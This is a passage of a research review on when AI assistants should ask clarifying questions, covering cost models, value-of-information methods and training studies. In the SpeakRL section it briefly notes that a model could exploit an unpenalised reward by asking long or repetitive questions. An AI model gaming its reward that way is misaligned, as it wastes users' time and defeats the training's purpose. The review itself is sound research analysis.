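Early questions thus recovered more than half of what these two models lost through incomplete requests. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, solving 67% after asking questions. But Li and colleagues didn't penalize agents for the number of questions they asked, so the results don't show how much of the client's time the questions took.

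In the real conversations between clients and freelancers behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came out in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. The rest came later, when an agent working alone would have had nobody to ask. The 11% recall on HiL-Bench without exploration also suggests that an agent should look through the available files before asking anything.

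### Plans, stated assumptions and reversible steps

An agent can also show the user a plan and wait for approval. Anthropic added a Plan Mode to Claude Code, its coding agent, because users sometimes stop paying attention when they have to approve dozens of separate actions. In Plan Mode, they can read, edit and approve the whole plan once.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a similar feature for spreadsheets at Microsoft. Twenty-four people each did one task with an agent that started work immediately and another with an agent that asked questions and then presented a plan. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

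| Average per task | Start at once | Questions and plan |
|---|---|---|
| User's time | 8.8 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Turns in total | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Share of requirements given after seeing the agent's edits | 41% | 14% |
| Tokens the agent wrote | 17,000 | 11,000 |

Planning moved the user's effort from correcting to answering questions, but didn't reduce it. The finished spreadsheets were similar, although people preferred working with the plan. Users may have spent some of the extra time learning an unfamiliar screen. The tasks were also short, and a user can correct a ten-minute spreadsheet fairly easily. Planning should save more when a wrong start wastes an hour, but the study didn't test this.

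The questions seem to have mattered more than the plan. People answered 88 of the 99 questions, and the questions brought out 37% of their new requirements, compared with 7% from reading the plan. Only ten of the 24 people changed the first plan. Planning by the agent alone does not replace the user's attention, at least with strong models. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a planning step raised weaker models' success rates, but mainly made stronger models cheaper to run and slightly lowered their success rates.

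Kumar and colleagues also told their agent never to repeat a question. If the user skipped one, the agent made an assumption and stated it in the plan, so that users could ignore questions they didn't care about and still see what the agent had decided.

Listing assumptions only helps with those the agent knows it is making, so the GPT models' confident false beliefs on HiL-Bench would never have been listed. Agents may also fail to follow up on the assumptions they do list. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that turns an engineer's brief into a calculation of the best shape for a part. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Restricting its questions to items it had marked as assumed removed those 45, but also lost three correct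 results because the agent didn't ask about some of the marked items. Software that automatically showed the user every marked item would avoid relying on the agent to ask.

If a step is easy to undo, the agent can often take it without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged nearly a million individual actions, without seeing everything that happened afterwards. An agent could ask for approval only before irreversible steps and keep copies of earlier versions for the rest. But the user can only undo a mistake after noticing it, and undoing it may also discard good work done since.

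An agent can tell the user something without stopping its work. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system with one tool that asks the user a question and waits for the answer, and another that informs the user while the robot carries on. The system also stores the user's answers as lasting preferences, so the robot doesn't have to ask the same question twice.

### What coding agents do in practice

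In Anthropic's records of Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

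Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Anthropic had Claude sort these reasons and acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

As users gained experience, they approved fewer steps in advance and interrupted more often. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users had evidently switched from approving each step to watching for mistakes, though the records don't show which took longer.

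## When a question saves the user effort

When a chat assistant or agent stops to ask a question, the user has to read it, work out an answer and type it. That effort is wasted if the assistant would have guessed right. Training assistants to ask more could therefore give users more work instead of less, depending on how often guesses go wrong and how much work a wrong guess causes.

### The break-even rule

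Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's guess is wrong, *R* the user's effort in repairing a wrong guess, and *Q* the effort of reading and answering a question. The user reads the right answer in the end either way, so that effort cancels out. Guessing adds *R* in a share *p* of cases, while asking adds *Q* every time. On average, asking saves effort if

*p* × *R* > *Q*, which is the same as *p* > *Q* ÷ *R*

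In the timed example, the user takes 15.75 seconds to read and answer the question, and 112.5 seconds to correct a wrong guess. To save the user time on average, the assistant should ask only when its chance of guessing wrong is above 14% (15.75 ÷ 112.5).

Those times were invented, but measured ones give a similar result. *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2021) reports times for 81 crowd workers on search tasks. On average, writing a query took 29.3 seconds, judging a result from its short summary took 6.3, and answering a question or choosing a suggested query took 8.3. If a bad query means judging five useless results and writing another query, it wastes about 61 seconds, and the threshold is again 14%, though the exact match is a coincidence.

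The researchers then used these times to simulate more than 12 million search sessions. Finding five relevant results took 338 seconds without questions and 209 seconds with five questions before the first results. Finding a single relevant result took 96 seconds without questions and 89 with one. A question at the start can improve everything that follows, so it saves more time in a long search. Asking after showing results was slower than not asking, taking 409 seconds to find five relevant results. The advantage of asking first largely disappeared when the researchers made queries quicker to write, because users could easily try again.

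In *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022) add that a very good question makes further questions unnecessary, while one that barely improves the search only creates more work.

### Bad answers, hidden mistakes and several questions

The simple rule assumes that the user's answer removes all doubt. In Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, paid participants read about a product and then helped a system find it by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to its questions. When the system relied on their answers, 78% of these were right, 9.5% were "not sure" and 12% contradicted the product's description.

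Suppose an assistant asks which of two meanings a user intended and gets answers of this quality. A "not sure" leaves the chance of error at *p*, and a wrong answer leads the assistant to the wrong meaning, so the chance of error after the question is 0.122 + 0.095*p*. Asking is worthwhile only if this is at least 14 percentage points lower than *p*, which requires *p* to be above 29%, about double the 14% threshold that would apply if answers were always correct. The threshold should usually be lower than 29% in practice, since people know their own aims better than the details of a product they have just read about.

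Wrong guesses that nobody notices can lower the threshold. If one wrong guess in five goes unnoticed and the user later loses an hour because of it, the average time lost to a wrong guess rises from 112.5 seconds to 810, and the threshold falls to 2%. If the unnoticed mistakes do no harm, the threshold rises slightly, to 17.5%.

An assistant that could ask several questions should estimate how much each would reduce the expected harm from mistakes, subtract the effort of answering it, and ask the best one if the result is positive. It can then repeat the calculation. But considering one question at a time can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a program needs two settings, each with ten equally likely values, and fails unless both are right. Guessing both fails 99% of the time. Learning one setting lowers this to 90%, which is too small a drop to justify a question. Learning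 both takes 31.5 seconds and removes the risk.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut estimated from the text of an email how likely the user was to want a calendar entry. It could then fill one in, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. If *g* is the chance that the user wants the entry, then

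expected value of acting = *g* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *g*) × (value if unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the entry and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wants it and 1 if not. Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases because it takes a little of the user's attention. LookOut should then do nothing when *g* is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%.

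These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before acting. If the user is in a rush, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act on less certainty. LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves. When it couldn't identify a date, it could also open the calendar at the most likely week instead of asking, and let the user do the rest.

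### Estimating the value of a question

LookOut had to consider only one goal, whereas a request to a current assistant can have any number of meanings, and the assistant has to decide which uncertainties matter. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more. They define the *value of information* of a question as

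value of a question = expected value of the best response after hearing the answer − expected value of the best response now

An assistant doesn't need to ask a question if every plausible answer would lead to the same response, no matter how uncertain it is about the answer. It also doesn't need to ask if it could find the answer in the conversation or the user's files.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this into a working method called REVOIR. They treat the exchange as a *conversational assistance game*, in which the user and assistant take turns and share a score. The user has an intent that the assistant can't see. The score is a reward for how well the result fits that intent, minus penalties for each question the user has to read, each answer they have to write and any wrong response they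 receive. In one version the game ends with the assistant's answer, while in the other the user can accept or correct it.

REVOIR uses a language model to predict what the user would do. This user model assumes that the user answers every question and, where corrections are possible, either corrects the assistant's answer or ends the conversation. On factual questions, REVOIR works as follows:

1. It lists five possible intents and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
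2. It drafts five questions and predicts how a user with each intent would answer them.
3. After each predicted answer, it updates the weights, drafts a response and estimates the reward.
4. It compares the best question with responding now, and asks only if asking scores higher.

The two scores are

value of asking = expected value of responding after the answer − cost of the question and the answer

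value of responding now = expected reward now − cost of the response + expected gain from a correction − cost of the correction

Suppose a user requests a letter to a landlord, and there is a 70% chance that they want a repair and a 30% chance that they want money off the rent. A letter with the right aim is worth 1 and one with the wrong aim is worth 0. The effort of asking and answering a question reduces the value by 0.05. If the user can't correct the letter, writing it now is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 0.95. If the user can correct it, and the effort reduces the value by 0.1, writing now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the assistant shouldn't ask. If a correction reduces the value by 0.2, writing now is worth 0.94, so asking is slightly better. The break-even rule gives the same results, since 0.3 × 0.1 is less than 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.2 is more.

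Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users. The table shows results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when users could correct its answers. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, with no corrections | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Reason step by step, then ask or answer | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
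| Ask whatever most reduces uncertainty | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.56 |

The last three methods scored almost the same, but REVOIR needed the least from the user. The comparison doesn't include a model that never asks but does accept corrections, so it doesn't show whether REVOIR's one question was worth asking. In a test where the assistant had to discover the user's preferences for household tasks such as making breakfast, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions asked about five times as many as REVOIR and satisfied 44% of the preferences.

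Giving a model more time to think didn't have the same effect. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer without REVOIR, it asked very few questions and its answers didn't consistently improve.

REVOIR accounts for effort less exactly than its formulas suggest. In the factual test, it penalized a message only if the message passed a word limit. The lowest limits in the main results were 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, so a 15-word question with an eight-word reply carried no penalty. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss the two program settings in the earlier example, and it can't ask about a meaning it hasn't identified.

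The scoring also did not penalize long answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often scored higher by answering at once than with any method that could ask a question, apparently because its answers covered several meanings. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors in several film and television versions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call such answers "shotgun-style", but this one has only about 75 words. By the timed example's assumptions, it would take 19 seconds to read, while a clarifying question followed by a one-line answer would take about 21, so the list was no slower for the user.

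Real users did not take part either. Nine people read some of the conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but accepted ten of the 18 answers it had rejected. Some of those answers looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, a kind of mistake that real users may miss.

### How questions affect what users check

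*Is That Clear?* tested 180 people to see whether questions from an assistant might make users less careful. Each person used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering, and for the rest it answered straight away. The answers were all about 200 words long, and two of the three broke a stated requirement.

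In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. If the user preferred to install it themselves, a flawed answer might respect that but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
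| Time deciding whether to use or change it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change to suit a preference | 19% | 11% |
| "Understood which requirements and preferences mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The researchers wrote the flaws into the answers in advance, so the study can't show whether questions make answers more accurate. People who had answered questions did save some effort. The answers they got fitted their preferences better, they asked for fewer preference-related changes, and they found the questions easy to answer. But the times in the table exclude the time they spent on the questions, so the study doesn't show whether they saved time overall.

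People who were asked questions accepted more flawed answers, mainly when the flaw was in a part the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those answers and 43% of answers with a flaw elsewhere, which is close to the 39% accepted by people who got no questions. They also pointed out the flaw less often when it was in a part they had discussed (23% of the time, compared with 37%).

Users can feel understood and still get a wrong answer, because the two depend on different things. When the assistant asks who will install the lock and then uses the reply, the user has good evidence that it understood that preference. The exchange is no evidence that the delivery date is right, but the user may feel that the whole matter of installation is settled. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, the user and the assistant may have met the grounding criterion for what the user wanted, but that doesn't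 guarantee that the assistant then did it. People may also have looked less closely at a paragraph because it matched their own choice. The study can't separate the two explanations, and the researchers suspect that both played a part.

People who got questions spent 46 seconds less on each answer but accepted 13 percentage points more of the flawed ones. By a rough calculation, this lighter checking does more harm than good if two in three answers are flawed and each extra mistake wastes more than about nine minutes. If only one answer in 20 is flawed, a mistake would have to waste about two hours. Questions about preferences are therefore riskiest when an assistant often breaks requirements or when mistakes waste a lot of time. The researchers suggest that assistants check their own answers more carefully on the points they have asked about.

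Pranav M R and colleagues tested whether better questions save effort. They had 76 people each describe six photographs to an assistant, which asked them questions and then wrote a description for an image generator. People could stop answering whenever they liked. Each person did half the rounds with an ordinary small model and half with a version trained to ask more useful questions.

| Average per round | Ordinary model | Trained model |
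|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Total time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The images from the trained model also matched the photographs slightly better. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although they read and wrote more words. But these users could find any answer in the photograph in front of them. Someone still working out what they want may find the same questions much harder.

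### When search users answer questions

Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied 74.6 million occasions when Bing showed a question above its results, with up to five answers that people could click on or ignore. People clicked more often if they had typed a long query, and 64% more often if they had phrased their query as a full question. "What are you trying to do?" got far more clicks than questions of the type "Which one do you mean?"

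People were about half as likely to click on a clarifying question when their query had several unrelated meanings as when it named one subject with several aspects, even though queries with several meanings seem to need clarifying most. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning is often much more common than the others and that the top results already cover it. If so, a wrong guess is unlikely, and it is sensible to skip the question.

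*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey, notes that web searchers can skip a search engine's question and go straight to the results. Users can't do this when a chat assistant waits for a reply before answering, so the assistant should be more certain that its question is worth the user's effort.

Users' wrong answers can also wear out their patience. In one version of Zou and colleagues' product search, the system received the correct answer whatever the participant said. Participants answered 11 questions per product on average, and 14% said they stopped because they were tired. When the system used their real answers, they answered 21 questions on average, and 34% said they stopped because they were tired. The participants were paid, so ordinary users would probably give up sooner.

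### Users who need different policies

A rule that suits the average user can suit many people badly. The table applies the break-even rule to variations on the timed example.

| User | Question | Wrong guess | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15.75 seconds | 112.5 seconds | 14% |
| Types 15 words a minute instead of 40 | 35.75 seconds | 175 seconds | 20% |
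| Types 15 words a minute but can click an answer in 2 seconds | 5.75 seconds | 175 seconds | 3% |
| Reads 100 words a minute instead of 240 | 21 seconds | 217.5 seconds | 10% |
| Spots a wrong guess after 60 words | 15.75 seconds | 52.5 seconds | 30% |
| Needs 30 seconds to get back to other work | 45.75 seconds | 112.5 seconds | 41% |

Open questions are hardest on people who write slowly, who also benefit most from answers they can click on. People who read slowly, perhaps because they are using a second language, benefit from more questions because a long wrong answer takes them so much effort to read.

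Experts in a hurry are usually better off with fewer questions because they tend to write more complete requests, notice mistakes sooner and lose more when a question interrupts other work. Their time may also be worth more, but that isn't a reason to ask less, since it applies equally to time spent answering a question and time lost to a wrong guess.

Novices may need the most help but be the least able to answer an assistant's questions. If a beginner can answer only 30% of the technical questions and otherwise says "I don't know", the threshold rises from 14% to 47%. People also take longer over questions they can't answer. In Zou and colleagues' study, they took 10.8 seconds on average to say "not sure" and 6.6 to answer correctly. A choice between two finished versions may work better, as in the graphic designer's case.

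An assistant could estimate these differences from a user's earlier conversations or let users set their own limits, as LookOut did and as REVOIR does with its word limits. Developers can also train a model to adjust to costs the user states.

### The privacy cost of a question

Answering a question may also mean revealing something private. If someone asks for help finding a holiday flat without stairs and the assistant asks why stairs are a problem, an honest answer may mean disclosing an illness. Counting words or seconds doesn't capture this loss of privacy, and the user can't undo it by correcting the assistant later. It should be added to *Q* in the break-even rule, so the assistant should ask only if the expected saving exceeds the effort of answering plus the user's reluctance to share the information.

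Some users will mind personal questions much more than others, and the assistant can't easily tell which. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count only reading, writing and receiving a wrong response as burdens on the user, so their method would treat a question about someone's health like any other question of the same length. Pranav M R and colleagues reward their model for each missing detail it recovers. That is harmless for photographs, but with personal requests it could encourage an assistant to draw out as much information as possible.

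Often the assistant can ask for less revealing information. When helping a user choose a flat, it can ask whether they need a lift without asking why. When drafting a sick leave request to an employer, it can leave a blank for the reason, which the user can fill in after copying the letter out of the chat.

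## Training that would move effort back to the assistant

An assistant can learn which questions are worth asking only if its training reflects what happens after it asks them, which preference training usually doesn't do. Researchers have tried scoring the turns that follow a reply, rewarding questions for the information they bring out, and telling the model how heavily to weigh the user's effort. Nearly all of this work relies on simulated users, because training takes far more conversations than people could supply.

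### Scoring the turns that follow

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants guess because raters see only one turn. They kept the usual training on pairs of better and worse replies, but judged each reply after the conversation had continued:

1. They took factual questions for which human annotators had given one or more answers, and created a simulated user for each answer.
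2. The model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then gave that user an answer.
4. Each of the seven candidates scored the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected. If a question tied with the direct answer, the direct answer won.

Suppose two of four users who ask about "football" mean the American game and two mean soccer. A direct answer can satisfy only two of them, but asking which game they mean can satisfy all four. If all four mean soccer, a direct answer can also satisfy all of them, and the tie-break favours answering.

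The researchers tested three small models on 1,960 questions. The scores below compare the models' answers with the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, after fine-tuning on sample questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, with further training on an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
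| Always ask, with further training on later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, with training on later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring the later turns improved the models' questions more than an ordinary reward model did. This supports the idea that judging a single turn is a poor way to identify useful questions. But both rewards ranked questions only against other questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ordinary reward model favors answering over asking a question.

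Models lost much of the gain when they could choose whether to ask. Llama 2's choices matched human judgements of whether a question was ambiguous in 54% of cases, compared with 52% for asking equally often but at random. It did better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly.

The gains from asking clarifying questions are probably inflated too. Llama 2's score rose from 17 to 28 on ambiguous questions, but it also rose from 25 to 38 on questions with only one accepted answer, where there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. A less encouraging explanation is that the simulated users knew the answer they were supposed to receive. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still hint at it, and a real person asking a factual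 question couldn't give such hints.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer tasks. A simulator with a hidden goal continues the conversation from each possible reply, and the reply's reward is the average score of those continuations:

reward = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. A judge model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

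In one example, a simulated user requested a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model replied first with questions about the user's preferences. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply rated the function above the questions. A score for immediate task success gave both replies zero, since the function was wrong and the questions contained no code. The reward that included later turns was much higher for the questions.

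| Measure, with simulated users | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained on later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Assistant's tokens per mathematics conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The improvements are modest in absolute terms, but the trained model achieved them while writing less. The training was less successful at teaching it when to ask for clarification. On a separate set of reading questions, the model asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones, up from 16% and 10% before training.

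Wu and colleagues also tested the three versions with 201 people, who each used one to write a blog post, a personal statement or a creative piece. People using the trained model took 10.4% less time than those using the original and 15.6% less than those using the version told to ask questions. They were also more satisfied. This is the best evidence here that training can save users effort, because the measured time included thinking as well as reading and typing. But everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether the trained model would have let people finish in fewer. One user complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it".

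### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

Simulating the rest of a conversation takes a lot of computation, and a score at the end of the conversation doesn't show which question helped. Some methods therefore reward each question separately, as the training on HiL-Bench did.

*SpeakRL* rewards a model for using the right format and for the quality of its question. A judge model checks whether the question is relevant, clear and specific, follows from the dialogue, and helps complete the task. After training on booking dialogues, Qwen2.5 7B completed 46.2% of tasks with a simulated user, up from 25.6%. The average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

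But direct optimisation did almost as well, with 45.7% success and 5.9 turns. It used pairs of dialogues, one in which asking led to success and one in which not asking led to failure, so the model could learn from the consequences without a judge. The judge in *SpeakRL* rates a question without checking what the user's reply adds. *SpeakRL*'s reward also has no penalty for needless questions, and the researchers warn that a model could exploit this by asking long or repetitive ones.

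Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure what the reply adds. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a fixed copy of the model to estimate how likely the right answer is with and without the user's reply:

information gain = ln P(right answer, given the reply) − ln P(right answer, without the reply)

In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward", a tax item, from a table that lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for more context, and the user only repeated the question. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, and the user answered 2019.

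Suppose the fixed copy gives the right figure a probability of 40% before the reply. If learning the year raises this to 90%, the information gain is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.4) = 0.81. The method multiplies the gain by 0.3, so the reward is 0.24. If the reply only repeats the question, the probability stays at 40% and the reward is zero. The copy must stay fixed, or the measure would change as the model learns. When the researchers let the model in training score its own questions, its results were much worse.

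Information gain can reward only questions that the model asks, so the researchers added a bonus for deciding correctly whether to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking when the request is ambiguous. It loses 0.3 for not asking in that case, or for asking when the request is clear. The researchers tested the parts of the reward separately with Qwen2.5 7B on questions about financial reports, scoring answers from 0 to 1.

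| Reward | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| Plus information gain | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Plus bonus | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| Plus both | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

The bonus mostly taught the model when to ask, and the information reward made its questions more useful. However, only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in the last row, the model would ask about 140 necessary and 218 unnecessary questions for every 1,000 requests. Its answers are the most accurate, but about three in five of its questions would waste the user's time. The bonus also requires labels showing which requests are ambiguous, which ordinary chat logs don't have.

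Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, extended this approach to open-ended requests. They removed information from 4,930 detailed requests to a commercial assistant. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knew the original request and revealed a missing detail when the model asked about it.

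DialogGRPO calculates the value of possible questions before training begins. At each point in a dialogue, a stronger model with access to the missing details proposes several questions, and the simulated user answers them. Each question receives a reward for the details it reveals, plus the average score of the final answers that can follow, minus a penalty for every extra turn. Training then favours the questions that received higher rewards than the alternatives at the same point.

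The table gives the share of requests on which each model asked a question.

| Model | Aim unclear | Aim unclear and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, told to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, fine-tuned on the best dialogues | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
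| Qwen3.5 27B, DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Leading models from earlier in 2026 still rarely asked clarifying questions about vague requests. An instruction made Qwen ask more often, but it asked almost as often about complete requests as about vague ones. Training taught it to tell the two apart, and simple fine-tuning on good dialogues produced most of that improvement.

The evidence that asking improved the answers is weaker. On requests with an unclear aim, the score for covering what the user wanted rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But it rose about as much on complete requests, from 0.58 to 0.74, although the model seldom asked about those, so training must also have improved its answers in some other way. On requests with an unclear aim that also lacked details, the score rose more, from 0.38 to 0.67, so the questions probably helped there.

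The trained model recovered fewer than one missing detail per question, so a request missing four details would take about five questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their results are probably an upper bound, since real users may give partial answers or refuse to elaborate. They also note that people's preferences can change or emerge during a conversation, while their simulated users' preferences were fixed.

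### Telling the model what effort costs

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, tell the model the price of a question and the price of each word in its final answer. The model can guess what the user meant, list answers for several readings, or ask. Its reward is

reward = accuracy − (price of a question × questions asked) − (price of a word × words in the final answer)

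where accuracy runs from 0 to 100.

One test question asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's team or the women's. Suppose the model knows both answers, and there is an 85% chance that the user means the men's team. Giving one answer takes three words, and listing both takes ten. The expected rewards are as follows, with the best choice in bold.

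| Price of a question | Price of a word | Guess | List both | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 70 | 50 | **83** |
| 20 | 0.1 | 84.7 | **99** | 79.7 |
| 20 | 5 | **70** | 50 | 65 |

Asking a question raises expected accuracy by 15 points, so it is better than guessing whenever the penalty for a question is smaller than that. This is the break-even rule in different units.

To train Gemma 2 9B, the researchers generated at least 192 simulated conversations for each training question, with varying penalties. For each question and pair of penalties, they found the choice with the highest average reward across all readings of the question, and fine-tuned the model on the best conversations in which it had made that choice. They repeated the process twice with the improved model. Averaging across readings prevents the model from learning to copy lucky guesses.

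On a combined set of ambiguous and clear factual questions, the trained model adjusted to the penalties better than two newer models that were given them only as instructions.

| Model | Asked, at question prices of 0 / 2 / 20 | Listed readings, at word prices of 0.1 / 0.7 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% / 43% / 18% | 29% / 15% / 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% / 34% / 50% | 24% / 22% / 25% |
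| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% / 30% / 22% | 67% / 65% / 58% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the price of asking rose. The trained model responded sensibly even to prices it hadn't seen in training, but it was less reliable on individual requests. When raising the price of asking from 0 to 20 should have changed whether it asked, it made the right change in 45% of cases on factual questions and 62% on financial ones. When a change in the price of a word should have changed whether it listed possible readings of the request, it made the right change in only 9% and 14% of cases, respectively.

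Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to training a model on the division of effort itself. It compares guessing, listing and asking, the same policies as in the timed example, and weighs the user's reading and answering against the quality of the result. The others reward questions or results, with at most a fixed penalty for length or turns. The penalties in this method can also vary with the user. A user who listens while driving could set a high penalty for words, and one who types slowly could do the same for questions.

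The timed example suggests what realistic penalties might be. If a wrong guess wastes 112.5 seconds and loses 100 points, a question that takes 15.75 seconds should lose 14 points, and a word that takes a quarter of a second to read should lose 0.22. But the method applies the same penalty to every question, whether the user can answer it with one word or has to look something up. The conversation also ends with the assistant's answer, so the user never has to repair a mistake. The reward doesn't count the assistant's own searches or hidden reasoning, and the model may ask only one question. Berant and colleagues set the penalties themselves and left inferring them from users' behaviour to later work.

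### Training for real users

Simulated users usually know what they want, explain it clearly and never lose patience. An assistant trained with them may come to depend on help that real users don't give.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the simulator matters. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B in the same way but with different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real people's WildChat messages. The researchers then had 283 people write a text over at least five turns, choosing at each turn the better of two assistants' replies shown side by side.

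People chose the assistant trained with the role-player over the untrained assistant 51% of the time, so training with the role-player made no measurable difference. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained assistant 58% of the time, and over the assistant trained with the role-player 57% of the time.

The assistant trained with the role-player had looked much better in simulation. It scored 88.5 out of 100 when tested with the role-player but 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The other assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5, respectively. Giving the role-player real opening messages and varied personalities improved results on a benchmark of real requests but didn't close the gap. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't significantly improve results on that benchmark, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

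These results seem to conflict with *CollabLLM*, in which training with a role-playing simulator did save people time. But the two studies used different models, rewards and measures. Suh and colleagues had people judge one reply at a time, so people could still prefer a finished draft to a useful question. Many of the reported comments were about how full, organised or natural the writing was. The study shows that training with a realistic simulator can produce replies people prefer, but not whether the resulting assistant saves them effort.

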